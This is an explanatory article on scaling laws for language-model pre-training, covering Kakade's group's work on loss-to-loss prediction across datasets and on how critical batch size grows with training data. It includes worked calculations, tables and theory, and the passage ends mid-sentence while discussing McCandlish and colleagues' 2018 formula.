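# Sham Kakade on scaling laws: loss-to-loss prediction and critical batch size

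## Scaling laws and what Kakade's group set out to predict

A scaling law for large language models is a formula that predicts, before training, how well a model will do based on its size and the amount of text in its training data. Researchers get the formula by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to a model far larger than any they have trained. A large run can cost millions of dollars, so a reasonable guess at its outcome is valuable.

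Sham Kakade is a computer scientist and statistician at Harvard University, which he joined from the University of Washington in 2022. The Kempner Institute's page *Sham Kakade* lists him as Rampell Family Professor of Computer Science, professor of statistics and co-director of the institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. In late 2024 his group posted two papers on topics that ordinary scaling laws leave out, one on loss-to-loss prediction and one on critical batch size. Younger colleagues led both papers, and Kakade is the last-named author.

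*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) examines how far a training run can be spread over parallel hardware before it starts wasting computation. Hanlin Zhang of Harvard led the paper, which appeared in October 2024 and was published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) followed in November 2024 and examines how to carry a forecast from one body of training text to another. It was published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2025. Its lead author, David Brandfonbrener, was a research fellow working with Kakade at the Kempner Institute and has since moved to Meta.

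A third paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026), had Zhang and Jikai Jin of Stanford as joint lead authors. Scaling laws usually predict loss, but this paper used benchmark scores instead. It estimated the score that 98% of models stay at or below for a given amount of training computation.

### Tokens, loss and compute

Pre-training is the first stage in building a language model. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training changes slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

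The loss measures how badly the model predicts tokens. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is zero if p is 1, 0.69 if p is one half, and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty per token. A loss of 2.53 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 8% on average, using the geometric mean.

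Researchers measure the cost of training in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that the field still uses. To process one token, each of the N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4N. That is 6N operations per token, and for D tokens the total compute is

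C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs. For 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that is 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The approximation is good enough for planning. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

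### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. In the notation that Kakade's group uses, their formula is

L(N, D) = [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β

where A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the loss becomes (A/N)^α. Their value for α was about 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. If the model and the dataset both grow without limit, the predicted loss goes to zero. That can't be right for real text, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten at some point.

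Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and fitted a different form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is not fully predictable. After the words "my sister lives in", many continuations are reasonable, and no predictor can give all of them a high probability. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

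Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from one of the original figures and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt from the research organisation Epoch AI. Their fit was clearly better, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the original fit was worse mainly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

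With these values, A/N^α in the worked example is 0.357 for 1 billion parameters, and B/D^β is 0.356 for 20 billion tokens. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 2.53. If compute increases tenfold, with parameters and tokens each growing by a factor of about 3.2, the predicted loss falls to 2.29. Another tenfold increase lowers it by less, to 2.13.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

A fixed compute budget can go to a large model with little data or a small model with a lot. The formula makes it possible to compare them. Here are three ways to spend 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, worked out with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues:

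| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 80 billion | 320 | 0.578 | 0.214 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 1.25 | 0.221 | 0.591 | 2.63 |

The split with the lowest loss is the compute-optimal one. Substituting C/(6N) for D in the formula leaves N as the only variable, and the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, a small percentage increase in parameters would lower the loss as much as the same percentage increase in tokens. For this budget, the optimum is about 0.94 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of C, so their ratio stays close to constant.

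Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model, making it 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all their runs. A loss measured midway, before the rate had come down, was therefore higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, which biased the comparison towards large models.

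DeepMind then tested the new advice. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and the one that used the fitted formula gave about 70, far from the other two. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave around 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later noticed that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the analysis under three readings of the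 counts and got about 20 each time.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, however, that the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often go far past 20 because a small model is cheaper to run. The top row of the table shows this trade-off. By the same formula, a compute-optimal run could reach a loss of 2.61 with only about 55% of the compute, but the resulting model would have about 0.69 billion parameters instead of 0.25 billion, making each token more expensive to generate.

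### Steps, batches and the length of a run

Nothing so far involves time. To see where time comes in, one has to look at how a run proceeds.

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer uses the errors to adjust every parameter once. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another, however much hardware is available. The work within a step can be divided, because the sequences in a batch don't depend on one another. In data parallelism, each chip (or group of chips) holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then average their proposed adjustments and all make the same update.

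In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues used a standard batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or 131,072 tokens. At that size, 20 billion tokens take about 152,600 steps. Doubling the batch halves that to 76,300. Suppose each step takes half a second, and twice as many chips can process the doubled batch in the same time. The run then shrinks from about 21 hours to under 11, while the total number of operations stays the same.

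Using more chips to process larger batches shortens a training run only up to a point. A larger batch only makes each update more accurate, and past some size the extra accuracy hardly helps. Doubling the batch and halving the number of steps then no longer reaches the same loss, so the run needs extra tokens. The critical batch size is where this waste becomes appreciable, which Zhang and colleagues define as 20% more steps than ideal scaling would need.

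Scaling laws based on total compute don't account for how long training takes. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote compute as C ≈ 6NBS, where N is the model size, B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of steps. B and S enter only as a product, so a small batch with many steps can use the same compute as a large batch with few, though one run may take a week and the other a month. Kaplan and colleagues treated batch size separately, with a formula relating the critical batch size to the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues chose their batch sizes by existing rules of thumb. In a post for the Kempner Institute, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the Chinchilla law overlooks wall-clock time, which they called a critical factor, and cited an Epoch AI analysis projecting that communication delays between chips will increasingly limit training. They wanted to predict the critical batch size from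 N and the amount of training data, D, and in particular to find out which of the two drives it. Earlier work had not separated their effects because model size and data usually grow together.

Kakade continued this work in an invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, where he discussed a simple quadratic model of training. According to Lang (2026), in *Kempner Institute Co-Director's ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort*, the model predicts critical batch size, among other things. Kakade said of the model, "It tells you which run will win, and by how much," which is a more ambitious goal than any in the 2024 papers.

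### A law for one dataset

The other gap is that a scaling law holds only for the dataset it was fitted to. Source code and English prose differ in how predictable the next token is, so there is no reason to expect them to share values of E, A or B. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary used to split text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

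Some of the advice applies across datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4, a collection of web text, and on code from GitHub, and both times found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. This may not be universal, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bi and colleagues in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for better data. Even where the rule for dividing a compute budget holds, it doesn't predict the resulting loss. A developer who has a good law for web text and is considering adding a large share of code would, on the standard approach, have to train a new set of models on the new mixture and fit the formula again.

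Brandfonbrener and colleagues wanted to avoid most of that expense by reusing existing runs. In their post for the institute, they also gave a scientific reason: they wanted to know how much, if any, of what a model learns from code carries over to English. They proposed pairing models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from different datasets, and relating the two losses by a power law after subtracting each dataset's irreducible loss.

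The subtraction depends heavily on E, which nobody can observe directly. It is an extrapolation to infinite model size and data, and it changes with the details of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, while Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 1.82 from a subset of the same runs. When Schaeffer and colleagues shifted every model's parameter count by a constant of up to about 40 million in either direction, E ranged from 1.565 to 1.897.

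## Predicting loss on a new dataset or task from existing training runs

A developer who has already fitted a scaling law to one dataset (dataset 0) can use loss-to-loss prediction to get a law for another (dataset 1) from a few extra runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fit a scaling law to the existing runs on dataset 0. This gives its irreducible loss, E₀.
2. Train a few small models on dataset 1, reusing model sizes and token counts from the runs on dataset 0.
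3. Pair each new model with the model of the same N and D from dataset 0. Every pair gives two losses, L₀ and L₁.
4. Fit the shifted power law L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁ to the pairs, where K is a multiplier and κ an exponent.
5. Apply this curve to the whole scaling law for dataset 0, which turns it into a law for dataset 1.

If there are many runs on dataset 1, E₁ comes from a scaling law fitted to them. With only eight runs, too few to fit a scaling law, the group fitted E₁ together with K and κ.

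The last step needs a scaling law that keeps its shape when the curve transforms it. The Hoffmann formula doesn't, because it adds two separate power laws, and raising their sum to the power κ gives a different kind of expression unless κ is exactly 1. The group therefore took Kaplan's formula and added an irreducible loss:

L(N, D) = E + [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β

The new constants then follow directly: α₁ = κα₀, β₁ = κβ₀, A₁ = K^(1/(κα₀)) × A₀ and B₁ = K^(1/(κβ₀)) × B₀.

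To test the method, the group trained 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets. FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus are mainly English text, ProofPile 2 is largely mathematical, and StarCoder is code. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and compute budgets from 2 × 10¹⁷ to 4.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. All used the same basic architecture and tokenizer. The group also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset with 10²¹ FLOPs, about 20 times the largest budget in the fits. It left these six models out of the fits to test extrapolation.

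### A worked translation from web text to code

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the two terms in the law for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, are (A/N)^(α/β) = 0.090 and B/D = 0.045. Their sum, raised to the power β, is 0.397. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.97 gives a predicted loss of 2.37.

For the step from FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, the fitted values are K = 0.63 and κ = 1.10. Raising 0.397 to the power 1.10 gives 0.362, and multiplying by 0.63 gives 0.228. With StarCoder's irreducible loss of 0.85 added, the predicted loss on code is 1.08. StarCoder's own scaling law, fitted directly to its 88 runs, also gives 1.08. The constants behind the two predictions are close as well:

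| | FineWeb-Edu law | Translated to StarCoder | StarCoder's own law |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| α | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| β | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| A | 6.68 × 10⁷ | 2.40 × 10⁷ | 2.23 × 10⁷ |
| B | 8.90 × 10⁸ | 3.57 × 10⁸ | 3.78 × 10⁸ |
| Loss at N = 10⁹, D = 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.37 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

This example shows that the translation is consistent, but it isn't a forecast, because K, κ and E₁ here come from the full set of StarCoder runs.

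Across all pairs of datasets, κ stayed between 0.88 and 1.13, while K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. An exponent κ of 1 means that loss falls at the same rate on both datasets as models grow. From FineWeb-Edu to FineWeb, κ is 1.00 and K is 1.01, so the two laws differ almost entirely in their irreducible loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that exponents are nearly the same everywhere and that researchers should study the coefficients. These results fit that view, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that fixing κ at 1 made extrapolations substantially worse.

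### Eight runs instead of 88

For the practical test, the group limited itself to eight of the 88 runs on the new dataset. It compared a translated law with a law fitted to those eight runs alone, and scored both on all 88 runs by R², the share of the variation in loss that a law accounts for. Depending on the dataset, the translated laws scored 0.986 to 0.991, and the laws fitted to eight runs alone scored 0.450 to 0.975. Laws fitted to all 88 runs scored 0.987 to 0.992, so translation was almost as accurate with 80 fewer runs on the new dataset.

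This is strong evidence for the method, but only within the range of small models that the comparison covers. Eight points are very few for fitting a formula with five constants, while the translation takes most of its shape from dataset 0 and needs only three new constants. A developer without a large set of existing runs would save nothing by using it.

### From training loss to test loss

The translation above is train-to-train prediction, in which each model's loss is measured on its own training data. The same kind of curve can link other pairs of losses. Train-to-test prediction relates a single model's loss on its training data to its loss on a text or task outside that data. Test-to-test prediction relates the losses of two models, trained on different datasets, on the same test. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the test loss is the loss on the correct answer given the question.

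A model's irreducible loss on unfamiliar data depends on what it was trained on. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the estimated irreducible loss is 2.12 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder, a code dataset. If those estimates are right, training a StarCoder model on more code would not bring its loss down to 2.12.

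The exponent κ determines how the benefit of a lower training loss changes along the way. If κ is above 1, the curve flattens as training loss approaches its floor, and each further improvement brings a smaller gain on the test. This happens when models trained on English are tested on code. A model trained on FineWeb keeps getting better at English long after its gains on StarCoder have become small. (The κ of 1.10 in the worked example is a separate quantity, since there the second model had trained on code.)

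If κ is below 1, equal reductions in training loss produce larger reductions in task loss as training loss falls. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, κ is 0.36 and K is 4.68 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu. On that curve, lowering the training loss from 2.97 to 2.87 lowers the ARC-Easy loss by 0.17, while lowering it from 2.27 to 2.17 lowers the ARC-Easy loss by 0.41. On HellaSwag, where κ is 1.08, both steps lower the loss by about 0.1. The group tentatively suggests that ARC-Easy questions resemble rare material in the training data, which models learn only if they are larger or trained for longer.

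Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, describe κ values below 1 as diminishing returns, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe them as increasing returns. With κ at 0.36, halving the excess training loss removes only 22% of the excess test loss, which is a poor return in percentage terms. But each further 0.1 drop in training loss lowers the test loss by more than the previous one did, which is what Brandfonbrener and colleagues mean by increasing returns.

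### Predicting a much larger model

A harder test used the 3.3-billion-parameter models. Suppose a developer has trained one large model on FineWeb-Edu and wants to know how an equally large model would do if trained on another dataset, but has only eight small runs on the new data. The table shows the average relative error in predicted test loss over the five other datasets. The MMLU rows cover the humanities and science parts of that exam benchmark.

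| Test | From FineWeb-Edu training loss | Test-to-test | From FLOPs alone | New scaling law from eight runs | Assume no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| MMLU-Humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 11.0% |
| MMLU-STEM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 11.5% |

Test-to-test prediction did best on HellaSwag, the only test on which it beat a plain curve from FLOPs to loss. On MMLU-Humanities its error was 23.1%, twice the error from assuming that the new data would make no difference. The group points to noise in the losses on the other benchmarks, which vary erratically from model to model, so test-to-test prediction uses one noisy number to predict another.

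Predicting from the FineWeb-Edu training loss, which is much steadier, worked better. That method had the lowest error on ARC-Easy and MMLU-Humanities, although the FLOPs curve did better on MMLU-STEM. Its error was lower than the FLOPs curve's by 0.1 percentage points on HellaSwag and 1.6 on MMLU-Humanities. These gains are modest, given that the method also used the result of a finished large run.

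### Why the irreducible loss limits long extrapolations

Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that poor estimates of irreducible loss often cause the failures in their fits, and they expect the same problem when extrapolating beyond the 20-fold range they tested. The shifted power law uses the excess loss, L₀ − E₀. As models improve, this excess shrinks, so a constant error in E₀ becomes a larger fraction of it.

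For FineWeb-Edu, the group's modified law gives E₀ = 1.97, while the Hoffmann formula fitted to the same runs gives 2.00. That difference of 0.03 is 3% of the excess over E₀ when the loss is 2.97, nearly 8% at 2.37, and 30% at 2.07. Among small models, adjusting K and κ can compensate for a wrong E₀, but the curve then bends the wrong way when extrapolated to larger models. The problem is worst when κ is well below 1, because the curve is steepest near E₀. With K and κ held fixed, a shift of 0.03 in E₀ changes the predicted ARC-Easy loss by about 0.15 when the training loss is 2.17. If a model's loss falls below the estimated E₀, the formula gives no prediction.

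Later work shows that fits to training runs can leave the irreducible loss, E, uncertain. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted a law to models of up to 600 million parameters and estimated E at 1.35, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), Luo, Zheng and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same 117 runs on source code. The Hoffmann formula gave an irreducible loss of 0.22 and a more flexible formula called Farseer gave zero, though both fitted the runs with an average error of about 1%. On a later run with 341 billion tokens, more than twice as many as any original run, the Hoffmann formula was off by 3.4% and Farseer by 0.1%.

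Forecasts get less certain the further they extend beyond the data, even if the floor is known exactly. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with synthetic runs, where an error in the exponent matters more with every tenfold step. Estimating the floor adds more uncertainty, because a different floor also changes the best-fitting slope and multiplier.

### Does the best model size depend on the data?

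The shifted power law has a surprising consequence: for a given compute budget, the best model size should be the same for every dataset that the curve connects. To see why, fix the budget C and replace D with C/(6N) in the modified law. The loss is then lowest where (A/N)^(α/β) + 6BN/C is lowest, which gives

N* = (GC/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = αA^(α/β)/(βB).

Translation multiplies α and β by the same κ, so a stays the same. It also multiplies A^(α/β) and B by the same factor, so G stays the same. More simply, L₁ increases with L₀, so the split between parameters and tokens that minimises one also minimises the other. This holds exactly only if a single curve fits all the loss pairs, including those from models trained on far too many or too few tokens for their size.

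The 528 runs don't settle whether the datasets share a common best model size. When the group fitted the modified law to each dataset separately, the exponent a came out between 0.50 and 0.52, close to what a common best size requires. The Hoffmann formula, fitted to the same runs, gave 0.50 for the four mainly English datasets, 0.46 for ProofPile 2 and 0.45 for StarCoder. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model 10 times larger if the exponent is 0.50, but only 7.9 times larger, with correspondingly more data, if it is 0.45. Yet the two formulas predict nearly the same losses. In the worked example on StarCoder, the Hoffmann formula gives 1.07 instead of 1.08. The evidence for a common best size therefore depends on the choice of formula, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues call it an open question how general the result is.

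Later experiments count against an exact rule. Luo and colleagues trained three code models with the same budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The loss was 0.2568 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.2538 at 150 and 0.2585 at 424. Code therefore seems to need far more data than the 20 tokens per parameter usually used for text. But the study had no matching large runs on English, and it trained on public code from GitHub while measuring loss on a company's internal code, so it isn't a clean test of the train-to-train claim.

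In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained models on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and looked for the best model size separately for knowledge questions and for code. Knowledge questions favoured larger models, while code favoured more data. At the smallest budget, changing the training mixture moved the best size for the same skill by almost 50%. If test-to-test curves held exactly, the best size wouldn't have moved, because whichever of two models had the lower loss on one dataset would always have the lower loss on the other.

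A mistake of this size raises the loss only slightly, though. A model 50% larger than the optimum for 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs has a loss less than 0.01 above the minimum, according to the corrected Chinchilla constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. Assuming the same best model size is a reasonable starting point for similar kinds of text, but a developer planning a large run on code should check that assumption first.

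### What moves the curves

The original experiments used one architecture and one training recipe, so they couldn't show whether the curves came from the data or the setup. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined this with over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). The researchers changed one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. All their curves compare the same model's losses on different texts, so they provide evidence about transfer to new tests but not about the common best size.

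Changing the pre-training data shifted the curves substantially. Model size, context length (how much text the model sees at once), learning rate and weight decay made almost no difference. The curves barely moved even when switching from Llama, a transformer (the standard design for language models), to Mamba, which processes text by a quite different mechanism.

Architecture had a small effect on benchmark loss, much smaller than that of the training data. After about 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a Llama model with 417 million parameters and a Mamba model with 421 million both had a loss of 2.90 on that dataset. Their average losses on five benchmarks were 4.04 and 3.88, with a wider gap on ARC-Easy, at 5.73 and 5.27. Training Llama on C4 web text instead raised its average benchmark loss to 4.78. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the power law fitted poorly for some models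 early in training. One group of published models was off the expected curve, perhaps because those models used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them.

*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same at the level of single tokens. The team, which is separate from the one behind the batch-size paper, trained models of up to 4.5 billion parameters with six optimizers. After the first 2,000 steps, changing the optimizer raised or lowered the loss by nearly the same amount across held-out text from FineWeb, the dataset they had trained on. For instance, a model trained with the optimizer Muon had a loss about 0.07 lower across validation batches than one trained with the more common Adam. The shift was less even when they tested the models on scientific papers and code. Moderate changes in architecture had a similarly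 even effect to changing the optimizer. The pattern broke when they trained one of the models on scientific papers or code instead of web text, and when they made one model's internal layers 12 times narrower. This agrees with the finding that data matters most, but it also shows that a large enough change to the model can break the pattern.

There are clearer exceptions. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide 64-layer model had a significantly lower training loss than a narrow 256-layer one but scored slightly worse on benchmarks. Outside language, Li and colleagues trained over 120 models on recordings of heart activity and found that κ depended heavily on the training method. It averaged 0.47 for transformers that learned by filling in hidden parts of the recordings and 0.13 for those that learned from diagnostic labels. This doesn't contradict the findings on language models, because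 those models all learned the same task, predicting the next token, but it does mean that a curve fitted under one training objective may be useless under another.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used 1,024 sequences per batch in all these tests and listed batch size among the settings whose influence they still wanted to check.

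## Estimating how large a training batch can usefully be

To measure critical batch size, Zhang and colleagues defined it relative to a target loss, which is the lowest loss that a model with N parameters reaches when trained on D tokens at the best batch size. If larger batches were equally efficient, a batch of size B would reach the target in D/B steps. The critical batch size, B*, is the largest batch size that reaches it in no more than 1.2 × D/B steps. At a given batch size, 20% more steps means 20% more tokens and compute.

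### From step counts to a batch size

The group took its standard batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens as the reference, after checking that doubling the batch around that size still roughly halved the number of steps. It trained each model at this batch size on about 20 tokens per parameter and recorded the loss on held-out text. It then trained the same model at other batch sizes, counted the steps Y that each run needed to reach the recorded loss, and fitted

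Y = a + b/B.

Here a is the number of steps that would remain with an unlimited batch, and b is the number of sequences the model would need if batches were tiny. A run processes Y × B = aB + b sequences in total. At the critical size, this total is 1.2 times its value at the reference batch, so aB* + b = 1.2 × (256a + b), which gives

B* = b/(5a) + 1.2 × 256.

For the model with 302 million parameters, a is 2,095 and b is 1.138 × 10⁷, so B* is about 1,394 sequences, or 714,000 tokens. The fitted curve gives 46,600 steps at a batch of 256 sequences and 10,300 at 1,394. Ideal scaling would give 8,550 steps at the larger batch. A batch of 4,096 would cut the steps to 4,900 but require 67% more text than a batch of 256.

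The learning rate complicates this procedure because developers have to match its decline to the length of the run, which was not known in advance here. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up and tested a running average of the model's parameters instead of the latest values. After each step, the new average is τ times the old average plus (1 − τ) times the current parameters. With τ = 0.9995, it mostly reflects the last 2,000 steps or so. Averaging cancels much of the random movement that individual batches cause, which is a large part of what a falling learning rate achieves, so the run can stop whenever the averaged model reaches the target. In tests on a 151-million-parameter model, this method was about as efficient as the widely used cosine schedule, even though the group had tuned the length of the cosine runs.

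### More data or a larger model

The main experiments used five models trained on C4 web text with the optimizer Adam, at batch sizes from 64 to 16,384 sequences. The group simulated large batches by adding up the results of smaller ones, so it counted steps and did not measure hours. These are the fits when model and data grow together:

| Parameters | Tokens at the reference batch | a (steps) | b (million sequences) | B* (sequences) | B* (million tokens) |
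|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 1,294 | 2.83 | 745 | 0.38 |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 1,752 | 5.68 | 955 | 0.49 |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 2,095 | 11.38 | 1,394 | 0.71 |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 2,460 | 19.45 | 1,888 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 3,897 | 43.38 | 2,533 | 1.30 |

In this comparison, B* grows as N^0.47, but N and D both increase 14-fold from the first row to the last, so either could explain the growth.

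Two further comparisons separated the effects of model size and data size. With the data fixed at 3.1 billion tokens, B* grew only as N^0.087, so a model eight times larger had a critical batch size about 20% higher. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters and the data varied from 0.28 to 4 times the usual amount, B* grew as D^0.47, so eight times the data raised it by a factor of 2.7. The data exponent hardly depends on the 20% threshold. It is 0.48 with a 10% threshold and 0.44 with a 50% threshold. Making models deeper instead of wider, or using longer sequences, had little effect on the result.

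The units in the data law are worth checking before using it. The formula is B* = 22.91 × D^0.47, and its caption gives D in billions of tokens. For 30 billion tokens, this gives a critical batch size of 113 sequences, but the paper forecasts 2,833. With D in millions, the formula gives 2,912, which matches the forecast apart from rounding in the constants.

The gap between 0.087 and 0.47 is large enough to make the main conclusion convincing at this scale. The data exponent is less certain because it comes from one model size and at most 25 billion tokens.

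### Why theory points the same way

The argument about model size relies on a known result for very wide neural networks. If a network's initial parameters and learning rates are suited to its width, its behaviour during training approaches a limit as the width grows, so two sufficiently wide networks trained on the same data in the same order have almost the same loss after every step. If this is true at every batch size, the networks need the same number of steps to reach a given loss, and so have the same critical batch size. The result doesn't specify how wide the networks must be. Zhang and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that a single width is enough for all batch sizes.

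To study the effect of data, the group analysed least-squares regression, a much simpler problem in which a model learns a linear relationship from noisy examples. The inputs vary in many directions, and the variance of the i-th largest direction falls as i^(−a). That direction's contribution to the signal falls as i^(−b). The exponents a and b are both above 1 and are unrelated to the constants in the step-count fit.

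With a constant learning rate and n = D/B steps, the avoidable error has two parts. Bias, which is the error left over from the starting point, shrinks as n^(−(b−1)/a). Variance, which comes from noise in the examples, is of order n^(1/a)/D and grows with the number of steps. If b is larger than a, the two balance at n = D^(a/b). A shorter run would leave too much bias, so this is the fewest steps that still give the best error rate, and the matching batch size is D/n, or D^(1 − a/b). Bias can't shrink faster than n^(−2), however, so raising b beyond 2a + 1 makes no further difference. The full result is

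B* of order D^(1 − a/min(b, 2a+1)).

If b is no larger than a, bias dominates and the critical batch is a single example.

With a = 2 and b = 3.8, the exponent is 0.47, as in the experiments. But the paper does not estimate a and b for text, and other values give exponents from just above zero to nearly two thirds. The informal version of the theorem puts the exponent below one half, but the formal version allows larger values, such as 0.6 when a = 2 and b = 5. The theory therefore explains why the critical batch size would grow with data but does not predict how fast.

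### What this implies for the length of a run

A run at the critical batch size takes 1.2 × D/B* steps, so the number of steps grows roughly as D^0.53. For 30 billion tokens, the forecast critical batch size is 2,833 sequences, and the run takes about 24,800 steps. For 120 billion tokens, the forecast is 5,416 sequences, and the run takes about 51,900 steps. Training on four times the data therefore takes about 2.1 times as long, provided the developer has 1.9 times as many chips and each step takes the same time.

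In compute-optimal training, ten times the data comes with a model ten times larger, and the run needs 100 times the compute and 3.4 times the steps. Larger models tend to have more layers, which must run in sequence, so each step is likely to take longer.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how large a training run can be if it lasts at most three months. Under its baseline assumptions, chips begin to spend much of their time waiting for data once a run exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOPs, and runs above about 10³¹ FLOPs are impossible even with very poor use of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives slightly higher figures, 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹, and calls the upper limit a "latency wall". It suggests that much larger batches might overcome both limits.

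Extrapolating the data law thousands of times beyond the experiments suggests that larger runs would leave less time for each step. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁸ FLOPs would use about 183 trillion tokens and take 2.4 million steps. To finish in 90 days, each step could take 3.2 seconds. At 10³¹ FLOPs, the model would be 32 times larger, and each step would have to take half a second to meet the same deadline.

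These limits may matter within a few years. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, estimated that a US network of data centres could have enough power by 2030 for training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. That range is above the point where data movement starts to make training less efficient, but below the latency wall.

### Other definitions and a cheaper measurement

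The curve Y = a + b/B is older than the 2024 paper. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues found that the steps S and the data D needed to reach a given loss follow

(S/S_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1,

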